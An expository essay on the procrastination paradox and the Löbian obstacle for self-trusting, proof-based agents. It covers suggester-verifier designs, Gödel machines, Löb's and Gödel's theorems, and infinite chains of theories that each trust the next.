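# The procrastination paradox and how self-trusting formal agents fail

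## Agents that act on proofs and trust their successors

In the procrastination paradox, an agent that acts only on proofs, and accepts the proofs of its successors, can put off its goal forever while proving at every step that the goal will be achieved. The paradox belongs to a small field between mathematical logic and AI theory that studies how a reasoning system could justify building, or becoming, another system that reasons as well as it does.

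Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the field's central difficulty in a long 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of close copies of themselves, like a tile repeating across a floor. Much of the work happened at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. According to the draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined their results with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

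The standard test case is an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same situation one step later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a press is still to come, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

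Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, compare the agent to a person who is always about to start some piece of work. The agent has clearly made a mistake, but it is much harder to say which step was wrong, because each one looks like something a careful reasoner would accept. The suspicious step is the inference from "my later self has a proof of this" to "this is true", and most of the logic below is meant to make that inference precise.

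### What a proof-based agent does

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple design. The agent receives an observation and chooses one action. It has a fallback policy, a fixed rule for what to do when nothing better turns up ("do nothing" is a reasonable choice, being unlikely to destroy the world). It also has a suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts, which proposes an action together with a formal proof. The proof has to end in the line

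EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where o is the observation, a the proposed action, f(o) the fallback action, and EU the expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A verifier checks the proof mechanically. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

The suggester doesn't have to be reliable, because the verifier rejects anything invalid. The agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback, provided that everything the proof system proves is true. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful, works in much the same way.

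In this design, an action determines both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot arm, and its own next internal state. Self-modification is therefore an ordinary action, and so is staying the same. The successor is whatever agent acts next, whether a new machine or the same agent one step later. The parent may create it only after proving that doing so is at least as good as the fallback. To prove this, the parent has to know something about how the successor will behave.

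A parent agent cannot decide whether to trust a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation and checking each case. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the parent could compute all of the successor's actions in advance, it would already know what to do in each case, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind smarter than their own. Existing verification methods might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general that runs a whole war is harder to verify, because it is useful for the strategies nobody else thought of. Even a successor no smarter than the parent is a problem if it goes on acting indefinitely,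 because it will find indefinitely many proofs, and the parent cannot replay them all before making its own first move.

So the parent has to reason about the successor's proofs wholesale. Write T for the proof system that the successor uses. The argument the parent would like to give runs as follows:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it takes either its fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
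2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
3. So whatever the successor observes, it does at least as well as its fallback.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's source code, without predicting its actions. Line 3 is simple logic. The parent also needs to know that the successor's fallback is no worse than its own, but this is a fact about the environment and causes no logical trouble. Human designers believe line 2 about any proof system they would put into a machine. But the parent acts only on proofs, so it has to prove line 2 in its own system, which is also T if parent and successor reason in the same way.

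### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A theory is a set of axioms with a mechanical test for what counts as a proof from them. The relevant theories are at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. PA has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it.

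PA is officially about numbers, but it can also be used to reason about proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and Kurt Gödel showed how to code such strings as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, for any particular number m, PA can calculate whether m codes a proof of φ in T. "T proves φ" can therefore be expressed in arithmetic as "some number m codes a proof of φ in T".

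The sentences φ and "T proves φ" are different. If T proves φ, then T also proves "T proves φ", because T can prove that a particular number codes a proof of φ. The agent needs the reverse inference, from "T proves φ" to φ.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is the stronger property: a sound theory is consistent because contradictions are not true, while a consistent theory can be full of false theorems. The two also differ in how one can write them down. Consistency fits into a single sentence, "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Soundness does not, because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The best one can do is an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula φ:

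if T proves φ(x), then φ(x), for every number x.

This list is the soundness schema, which logicians call uniform reflection. Line 2 of the parent's argument is one entry in it. A theory has self-trust if it includes the schema for itself, as does an agent that accepts the schema for a successor using the same theory.

### The Löbian obstacle

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules out self-trust for consistent theories. It states that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove "T proves G", which amounts to the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency,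 it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

The soundness schema for T includes the sentence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, this sentence amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. A theory that accepts its own soundness schema therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof-based agent that uses one can prove that any action, however bad, is at least as good as the fallback.

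A theory T cannot keep the useful entries of the schema just by dropping the one for 0 = 1. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ, so the entries it can prove add no new conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this follows quickly from Gödel's result. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add the negation of φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding the negation of φ causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and so T proves φ.

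The parent needs the instance of the soundness schema for "action a is at least as good as the successor's fallback", for all observations and all actions. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if T proves that every action in every situation is at least as good as the fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. No sensible theory proves this about a sensible fallback, so the parent cannot establish line 2, and the argument for building the successor fails. This is the Löbian obstacle. A consistent theory cannot accept its own soundness schema, so by this argument a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, even if the successor is perfectly reliable or is the same agent with its code unchanged.

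Gödel machines also face the obstacle. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, but its unchanged self would still act on proofs, and the machine cannot prove that this self is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that its unchanged self is inconsistent and will find a bogus proof that leads it, by luck, to adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged.

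An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Adding the soundness schema for PA to PA gives a stronger theory, which is sound if PA is, and an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses PA alone. But each successor's theory must be one step weaker, so an agent that starts seven such steps above PA can justify only seven rewrites by this argument.

The obstacle helps in the button problem. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that what its later self proves is true. It therefore cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares see the obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and they warn that removing it could easily bring the paradox back. *Vingean Reflection*, a later list of open problems, describes the research as trying to avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. It adds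 that some constructions already do this, but that researchers have not properly explained what else they want from a construction.

How much this matters outside formal logic is open to dispute. Fallenstein and Soares concede that agents reasoning about the world through formal proof are unrealistic. They argue, however, that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that an agent seeking very high confidence in its successor's code would probably use some form of it, as people already use formal methods for software such as autopilots. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the point that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. But avoiding the Löbian obstacle is not enough to avoid the procrastination paradox.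 An early system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities, suffered from the paradox in almost the same form.

### Consistent theories with false theorems

Since full self-trust makes a theory inconsistent, the natural repair is to weaken the trust until the contradiction goes away. But consistency isn't enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Otherwise, PA would refute that axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that used the extended theory would never contradict itself, but it would be certain that PA proves every sentence.

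A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every consistent theory has a model, so "PA plus the inconsistency of PA" has one too, but it cannot be the standard one. Any such model contains the ordinary numbers and also extra elements, called nonstandard numbers, that are larger than all of them.

This model contains an element m that satisfies the formula "m codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". The element m must be nonstandard, because PA proves for each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. Nobody could write out what m codes, since a real proof has a finite number of lines. The reference entry *standard provability predicate* states that nonstandard numbers do not encode standard proofs.

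The same model also shows why PA lacks self-trust. In it, "PA proves 0 = 1" is true and 0 = 1 is false. Whatever PA proves is true in all of PA's models, so PA cannot prove that if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. When an agent using PA learns that its successor has a proof, it cannot rule out that the proof's code is a nonstandard number.

Whether one can believe a theorem of a merely consistent theory depends on the theorem's form. A Π1 sentence has the form "every n passes a mechanical check". For example, "the roof never leaks" has this form, where the check for day n is a look at the ceiling. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some n passes a mechanical check", such as "the parcel arrives some day", where the check is a look at the doormat. "T is consistent" is Π1, since it means that every number fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. "T proves φ" is Σ1. An agent's goals can take either form. "At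 no time does the AI destroy the world" is Π1, if a computer could simulate the world, and "someone presses the button" is Σ1.

If a Π1 sentence is false, some ordinary number fails the check, and PA can refute the sentence by proving that this number fails. A consistent theory that includes PA therefore proves no false Π1 sentences. For example, if it proves that the roof never leaks, the roof never leaks. But a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences, and the goal of the agent with the button is a Σ1 sentence. "PA is inconsistent" is another, and a consistent theory can prove it even though no ordinary number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

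The example, "PA plus the inconsistency of PA", is also ω-inconsistent. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves "some n has property F" and also refutes F for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is like a debtor who insists that he will pay some day but, when asked about any particular day, says it will not be that one. "PA plus the inconsistency of PA" proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and it refutes this for every number one can name. An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of the refutations, and finitely many of them do not contradict the claim that some n has property F.

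*On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) notes that a sound theory cannot be ω-inconsistent. If the theory's refutation of F is true for each ordinary number, then no ordinary number has F, and the theorem "some n has F" is false. The converse fails, since some ω-consistent theories prove false sentences of a more complicated form.

Suppose an agent's theory proves "someone presses the button at some step" but refutes a press at step 0, at step 1, and at every later step one can name. In every model of that theory, the press happens at a nonstandard step, which never comes in the real world. An agent can fail this way even if its theory is consistent. In an early attempt to get around the obstacle, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the soundness of the next. These theories are consistent, but they are unsound, meaning they prove some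 false statements, as Fallenstein remarked in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* after another MIRI workshop in December 2013.

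## The button that a self-trusting agent never presses

In the simplest version of the button problem, every agent in the sequence uses the same theory T, which includes the soundness schema for itself. Gödel's theorem already shows that such a theory is inconsistent, and the button problem adds an example of how the inconsistency would mislead an agent.

### The case for waiting

In the version by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that does nothing keeps its source code unchanged. With every step spelled out, its reasoning is this:

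1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step I will run the same code in the same situation.
2. That code does nothing only if it has found an argument that someone will still press the button later. Otherwise it presses.
3. If I find such an argument at the next step, its conclusion is true, because I reason correctly.
4. So either I press at the next step, or someone presses after that.
5. Someone presses the button in both cases, so I lose nothing by waiting.

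The agent can confirm lines 1 and 2 by reading its own code, and lines 4 and 5 follow by simple logic. Line 3 is the self-trust step. Fallenstein and Soares leave it implicit. Their agent goes straight from "I must have found an argument" to concluding that the button will be pressed, and most readers will fill in the missing line without noticing.

The agent does nothing. One step later it finds the same argument for waiting, as line 2 allows, and does nothing again. This repeats at every step, so the button is never pressed and the argument's conclusion is false.

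### The same argument as a formal proof

The formal version is a special case of a general result about self-modification. An agent has observed o and is considering an action a, which will leave it with a new policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every observation. The new policy belongs to another suggester-verifier agent, which checks proofs in a theory T′ and has its own fallback policy f′. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent's theory T proves the following:

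- Action a is worth the average, over the possible next observations o′, of EU′(o′, π(o′)), where EU′ is the expected utility at the next step. (They add a term for the chance that something interferes with the agent, so that π no longer describes what it does.)
- If the agent took action a and then followed the new fallback policy, it would do at least as well as by taking its old fallback action now.
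- Whatever T′ proves is true. This is the soundness schema for T′.

From these assumptions, T proves the target theorem EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), so the agent may take action a. By the soundness schema, the new policy always does at least as well as its fallback. Replacing the new policy's fallback actions with the actions it actually takes therefore cannot lower the average, which was already high enough with the fallback actions.

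The first two assumptions are about the environment, while the soundness schema is about logic alone. Ideally, the schema would hold with T′ = T, so that an agent could keep its theory when it rewrites itself. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences also makes it possible to write down such a theory, which extends ZFC with axioms about its own proofs.

For the button problem, Fallenstein and Soares use a single observation ô and two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. The fallback action is to press. The values are

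EU(ô, 1) = 1

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)),

where π is the agent's own policy. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next step yields. Because the fallback is to press, the target theorem for waiting is EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1. T proves it as follows:

1. The action π(ô) is either 1 or an action a for which T proves EU(ô, a) ≥ 1.
2. If π(ô) is 1, then EU(ô, π(ô)) = 1.
3. If T proves EU(ô, a) ≥ 1, then EU(ô, a) ≥ 1, by the soundness schema.
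4. So EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ 1 in both cases, and this is the value of waiting.

A suggester that finds this proof can propose action 0. The verifier accepts the proof because each line follows from T's axioms, and the agent waits. The proof doesn't depend on the time, so the same proposal succeeds at every later step. The design was supposed to do at least as well as its fallback, but the fallback alone would have pressed the button immediately.

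The equation for the value of waiting also doesn't always determine that value. If the agent's policy is to press, the equation correctly gives waiting the value 1, because the press would come one step later. But if the policy is to wait, π(ô) is 0 and the equation reduces to EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true of any number. To match the story, we have to add the assumption that waiting is worth 0 if nobody ever presses. The proof works with or without this assumption, since it uses only the equation.

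### How the contradiction arises

With the addition, T is inconsistent, and we can show this without Gödel's theorem. The agent's policy is a program that halts, and T can prove what any halting program outputs by tracing its computation. So T proves that the program outputs 0 at every step and that waiting is therefore worth 0, but T has already proved that waiting is worth at least 1.

The same argument works without a suggester. Let L_i be the statement that some agent later than i presses the button, and let agent i press exactly when T does not prove L_i. If agent i+1 does not press, then T proves L_{i+1}, and by the soundness schema L_{i+1} is true. So either agent i+1 or a later agent presses, which means L_i is true. T can carry out this reasoning for all i at once, so it proves that every L_i is true. It then also proves that it proves every L_i. By the agents' rule, this means that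 nobody presses, which contradicts every L_i.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T also proves that pressing is strictly better than waiting. What an agent does then depends on which proof its suggester finds, and one might dismiss the paradox as just another result of the inconsistency. Fallenstein and Soares concede that the problem could be an artefact of making agents use formal proofs, since Gödel's and Löb's theorems rely on much of the structure of such proofs. But they argue that the informal version doesn't depend on how the agent works and requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. As evidence, they cite two different attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, both of which were shown to fail by formal versions of the button argument.

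Soares and Fallenstein describe the inference one would like an agent to make about a smarter successor: it reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. This is line 3 of the informal argument, applied to a different machine. The two failed attempts are fairly good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one formalism. However, their designers were trying to get this kind of trust, so the failures are weaker evidence about reasoners that have no general beliefs about their own reliability.

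### The agent that presses at once

Now suppose that T is a consistent theory without self-trust, such as PA or ZFC, and keep the rule that agent i presses exactly when T does not prove L_i. Every agent then presses, starting with the first:

1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent.
2. If agent j presses, then T does not prove L_j, so T is consistent.
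3. L_i says that some later agent presses, so L_i implies that T is consistent. T can prove this implication.
4. If T proved L_i, it would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.
5. So a consistent T does not prove L_i for any i, and every agent presses.

Every agent presses the button, but T cannot prove that any of them will. T can formalise this argument, so it proves that L_i is true exactly when T is consistent. To prove that a later agent will press, T would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

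This argument also fills a gap in Fallenstein and Soares's remark that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox through the Löbian obstacle. ZFC cannot support their proof that waiting is fine, but that alone doesn't show that no other proof exists. For agents that follow the rule above, Gödel's theorem rules out every other proof.

No program can decide in general whether T proves a given sentence, so the rule is an idealisation, and a real agent has to stop searching at some point. But if the agent runs the same halting program at every step, a simpler argument shows that it presses the button. Suppose its suggester found a valid proof that waiting is worth at least 1. The agent would then wait forever, T could prove this by tracing the computation, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the verifier rejects every proposal to wait, whichever suggester the agent uses.

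Agents with different programs can sometimes justify a delay. If agent 1 has a suggester that never proposes anything, agent 0 can work out that agent 1 will press the button, so agent 0 can safely wait. This works only because agent 0 can compute what agent 1 will do. By the Vingean principle, it could not compute every decision of a smarter successor.

The choice of fallback matters too. If the fallback were to do nothing, the agent could justify waiting without any trust, since waiting is at least as good as waiting. It could also justify pressing, since no outcome is worth more than 1, but it would press only if the suggester proposed it. The Löbian obstacle makes the agent press only because pressing is its fallback when it cannot prove anything better.

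In other problems, the same caution leads to a bad decision. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* considers a sequence of agents that all use PA and can each quit, explode or continue. Quitting has a payoff of 0 and exploding has a payoff of −10. If agent n continues, it gets 1/2ⁿ plus the payoff of the next agent's choice. The best outcome is for every agent to continue, which gives agent 0 a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Each agent goes through a list of action-payoff pairs and takes the first action that PA proves to be worth at least the listed payoff.

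Suppose the first item on the next agent's list pairs exploding with a payoff above −10. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that exploding is worth that much, so the next agent moves on to the next item and doesn't explode. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that claim, and the next agent would explode. The current agent cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that continuing is safe. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits and forgoes a payoff it could have had without risk.

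The same post describes a case in which Löb's theorem gives the agents the trust they need. Suppose PA proves that the first entry on every agent's list is continuing, with a payoff slightly below the value of continuing forever. If PA proves that everyone continues, then it proves that continuing reaches that payoff, so every agent's first search succeeds and everyone does continue. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that everyone continues. The post calls this argument too fragile to build on, because it fails if any agent has to consider exploding before reaching the right entry for continuing.

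The button agents cannot use this shortcut. In the game of quitting and continuing, a proof that everyone will continue makes everyone continue, but in the button problem, a proof that someone will press the button makes the agents wait, which helps to make the proof's conclusion false.

### Gödel machines

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that it is better than waiting for a later one. A machine that leaves its code as it is continues to search, so the utility of doing so already takes into account any better rewrite it would find later.

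Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on forever. The Löbian obstacle therefore affects the fallback itself, and they argue that this is why the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on unchanged.

Suppose that every step is exactly like the last, that the machine waits by default, and that it presses the button only if it proves that pressing is strictly better. If it found such a proof, it would press one step later for the same reason, so waiting would be worth exactly as much as pressing. The theory could prove this too, and would contradict itself. So if the theory is consistent, the machine never finds the proof and never presses, even without any self-trust.

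Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version in which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as continuing. Pressing is then easy to justify, because no outcome has a utility above 1. A utility function that favours an early press could also help. But neither change lets the machine prove that its own theory is reliable, and it would still need that proof to approve a substantially different machine that uses the same theory.

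Schmidhuber is less worried about the limits of proof, because he argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This argument seems incomplete, because the designers who give a machine its theory presumably believe that the theory's theorems are true. They can use this belief to approve a successor that the machine cannot approve, even if they otherwise know no more about the successor than the machine does.

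The optimality theorem assumes only that the theory is consistent. Consistency is enough if the machine has a finite lifetime and its world is fully known and computable, because the theory could then calculate the payoffs, and a consistent theory cannot contradict its own calculations. But if the goal has no deadline, as with the button, a consistent but unsound theory can prove that a rewrite will eventually lead to a press when it won't, and the machine would then carry out a worthless rewrite.

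### An argument without a base case

In the original argument, the faulty step is line 3, the assumption that the agent's later arguments have true conclusions. The failure is odd, because the designers of a sound agent correctly believe the same thing about it. But adding this belief to the agent's theory produces a new theory, and the belief must then cover the new theory's proofs as well, including those that rely on the belief itself. Even if the old theory was sound, the new one proves that someone will press a button that nobody ever presses.

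One can also diagnose the error as a recursion without a base case. A recursive definition reduces each case to another one, and it needs a base case at which the reduction stops. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. Without the last clause, the definition never produces a number. The agents use the following rule:

someone presses at step i or later if agent i presses, or if someone presses at step i+1 or later.

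If nobody ever presses the button, answering "no" at every step satisfies this rule, but so does answering "yes" at every step. The agents notice that each "yes" follows from the next one and conclude that the answer is "yes", even though no actual press supports any step in this chain.

A deadline would supply the missing base case. If the agent at step 100 can only press the button, the agent at step 99 can safely wait, and so can all the agents before it. They may all put the task off until the last moment, but one agent will press the button, and T can prove this without trusting itself. The number of steps need not be fixed at the start. The first agent could let its successor choose any number, as long as that number then goes down by one with each delay. It is enough that every chain of agents relying on later agents is finite. Logicians call a relation with this property well-founded.

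A base case removes the unlimited trust that the exercise was meant to provide. The goal was an agent that could approve a successor that reasons as well as it does, which could approve another such successor, and so on indefinitely. With a countdown, the chain eventually reaches an agent that cannot trust any successor. The descending theories that allow only seven rewrites have the same limitation.

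Giving the agents a deadline without changing their theory is also not enough. If T still contains its own soundness schema, it is inconsistent whatever the agents do, and a suggester can use it to justify any action. The limit therefore has to apply to the theory's statements about its own proofs.

A person can see immediately that pressing now is the only way to be sure the button gets pressed, even with infinitely many steps ahead. A program that presses now is easy to write, but it is much harder to find a general rule that makes an agent press the button and also lets it approve harmless changes to its own code. One natural attempt gives each agent a different theory that trusts only the next agent's theory, so that the chain of trust can continue forever without any theory trusting itself.

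## An infinite chain of theories, each trusting the next

Suppose agent 0 uses a theory T_0, agent 1 uses T_1, and so on, and every T_i proves the soundness schema for T_{i+1}. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, since no theory proves its own soundness schema, and because the chain never ends, no agent runs out of successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's consistent but unsound sequence, which they called a waterfall, was of this kind.

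Any other construction of such a chain would also have been unsound. In a 2013 technical note, Yudkowsky reported a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that rules out true waterfalls. The Procrastination Theorem states that if every T_i extends PA and proves the soundness of T_{i+1}, then every T_i has only nonstandard models. The ordinary numbers are therefore not a model of any theory in the chain, so each theory proves something false about them.

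### Every agent waits for the next

The button problem gives a short proof. Write P_i for "agent i presses the button". The agents follow the same rule as before, except that each one searches for proofs in its own theory:

P_i holds exactly when T_i does not prove L_i.

L_i holds exactly when P_j holds for some j > i.

These definitions are circular, since L_i is about proofs of later sentences of the same kind, but Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a formula that satisfies them. The argument used for the self-trusting theory then works in T_i, with trust in T_{i+1} replacing self-trust. Either agent i+1 presses, or T_{i+1} proves L_{i+1}, which is then true by the soundness schema for T_{i+1}. In either case, some agent later than i presses, so every T_i proves L_i. Every agent therefore has its proof and waits, so nobody presses and every L_i is false. A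 theory that proves a false sentence about the ordinary numbers cannot have them as a model, which proves the theorem.

The theories are also ω-inconsistent. For any particular agent j, some standard number codes the proof of L_j in T_j, and PA can check this. So T_0 proves of each particular agent after agent 0 that it does not press, but it also proves that some agent after agent 0 presses. In every model of T_0, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number. The same goes for every other theory in the chain.

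With a single self-trusting theory, this argument led to a contradiction because the theory could prove for all agents at once that nobody presses. T_0 can prove this for each agent separately, but to cover all of them in a single proof, it would need some general fact about the chain, such as that every theory trusts the next. The Procrastination Theorem doesn't assume that T_0 can prove any such fact, or even that T_0 can prove that T_1 trusts T_2.

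Every theory in the chain proves a false sentence of its own, so an agent can't avoid the problem by starting further down. Earlier theories also inherit the errors of later ones. If T_{i+1} proves φ, then T_i proves that it does, and φ follows in T_i by the soundness schema. T_0 therefore contains all the other theories. T_1 is still useful because an agent that uses T_0 can approve a successor that uses T_1, but not one that uses T_0.

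### What the proof assumes

The proof uses only one instance of T_i's soundness schema for its successor, the one for L_{i+1}, so T_i doesn't need the others.

L_i is about all later agents at once, so writing it down requires one formula that defines the whole sequence by expressing "y is an axiom of T_x" for a variable x, rather than a separate description of each theory. T_i must also recognise the next theory under this common description. If a program lists the axioms of every theory in the chain, both conditions hold, because a formula can describe the program and PA can trace what it does. Yudkowsky's note doesn't list definability among the theorem's conditions, but the theorem's proof relies on it, as does the button proof.

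The theorem also covers sequences that arithmetic can define but no program can list. In such a sequence, T_i may not be able to prove which theory comes next. This can be fixed by adding to every theory all true sentences up to some fixed complexity, high enough to identify each successor. If T_i proves the soundness schema for T_{i+1}, it also proves the schema for T_{i+1} plus these truths. The button proof then shows that the enlarged theories prove false sentences. Since the added sentences were all true, the original theories must have been unsound.

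The assumption seems mild for artificial agents. If each agent writes its successor's code by running a program, the sequence of theories is computable, at least when the agents receive no uncomputable input.

The agents' unlimited search is an idealisation here too. They become real programs if each agent i has a limit f(i), checks every proof whose code is at most f(i), and presses if none of them proves L_i. Whether an agent presses can then be checked mechanically, so L_i is a Σ1 sentence.

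The argument still works if the limit is high enough for agent i to find the proof of L_i. If each theory has its trust in the next one as an axiom, the proofs for different agents differ only in the number i. Their length therefore grows very slowly, and a simple formula can give a sufficient limit for every agent. (Raising the limit makes the proof slightly longer, because the limit appears in L_i, but the proof grows by much less than the limit does.) The agents are now ordinary programs that always halt, and T_i uses its trust in T_{i+1} only for a Σ1 sentence, which is the kind an agent has to believe to leave a task to its successor.

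### When the agents can see the whole chain

The Procrastination Theorem allows the theories to be consistent, but they cannot be if PA proves that the trust continues forever. This holds even if each theory trusts the next only to be consistent. Suppose a program lists a chain of extensions of PA, and PA proves "for every n, T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent". Then all the theories are inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) credits this result to the logicians Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay.

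Fallenstein remarks that a Löbian argument shows this, and it takes only a few lines. Let A be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent". PA can argue:

1. Suppose that PA proves A.
2. Every T_n extends PA, so every T_n proves A, and in particular that T_{n+1} is inconsistent.
3. But T_n also proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, so T_n is inconsistent.
4. This holds for every n, so A is true.

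PA has now proved "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem it proves A, and since PA is sound, A is true.

This rules out the most obvious definition of a waterfall, in which T_n is PA plus the axiom "if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ" for every φ. PA can prove from this definition that each theory proves the next one consistent, so all the theories are inconsistent.

Each T_n is defined through the one after it, and there is no last one, so it isn't obvious that any theories satisfy the definition. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, by Stiennon, presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories does. Gödel's method for self-reference shows that such a sequence exists. To show that it is unique, suppose two sequences satisfy the definition. If PA proves that they agree, then so does every theory in them. The theories' extra axioms mention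 only what theories in their own sequence prove, so the axioms of one sequence can replace those of the other, and the sequences do agree. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves outright that they agree.

Since the definition has only one solution, finding any sequence that satisfies it identifies that solution. Let every T_n be a theory with a contradiction as its axiom. An inconsistent T_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, so PA plus trust in T_{n+1} also proves 0 = 1. The sequence of inconsistent theories therefore satisfies the definition, and it is the only one that does.

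Like the naive waterfall, the agents' rule for when someone presses the button has no base case. The rule has two solutions, however, while the waterfall has only one, by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the contradiction by attaching a condition to the trust, so that each theory trusts the next but PA cannot prove this for the whole chain. The drawback for a designer is that agent 0 can justify handing over to agent 1 but cannot prove in PA that every later handover will also be justified, even though an outside observer can see that it will.

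### How much trust a true chain can carry

Logicians had studied such chains for other reasons. The familiar theories of mathematics, from fragments of arithmetic up to strong set theories, appear to line up by strength, with no infinite descent. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, describes explaining this pattern as a major open problem, because the pattern does not hold for theories in general. There are infinite sequences of sound theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. An infinite chain of sound theories can therefore support some trust in each successive theory, and the question is how much.

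A theory is Σ1-sound if all the Σ1 sentences it proves are true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) includes a theorem that there is a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ1-sound. These theories extend elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. The theorem appears to contradict the button proof with limited search, which also used only trust in Σ1 sentences.

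The two results are compatible because of the search limits. The button proof requires T_i to prove that agent i+1 finishes its search and either presses or doesn't. This is easy if a single formula gives all the limits and PA proves that it always yields a number. In a chain of Σ1-sound theories, no such formula gives limits that are high enough, because the theories' proofs that their successors are trustworthy get longer too quickly. T_i could instead trace agent i+1's search step by step. But the code of that trace would exceed agent i+1's limit, so agent i would need a higher limit than agent i+1, which would need a higher limit than agent i+2, and so on. This is impossible because the limits are whole numbers, which cannot decrease forever.

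So Σ1 trust is fatal when it is uniform, as when every agent has it as an axiom, but it can be harmless when each theory has to establish it by an ever longer calculation. I doubt a designer would choose the second kind of chain by accident, but its existence shows that the claim "a computable chain with Σ1 trust must be false" is too strong.

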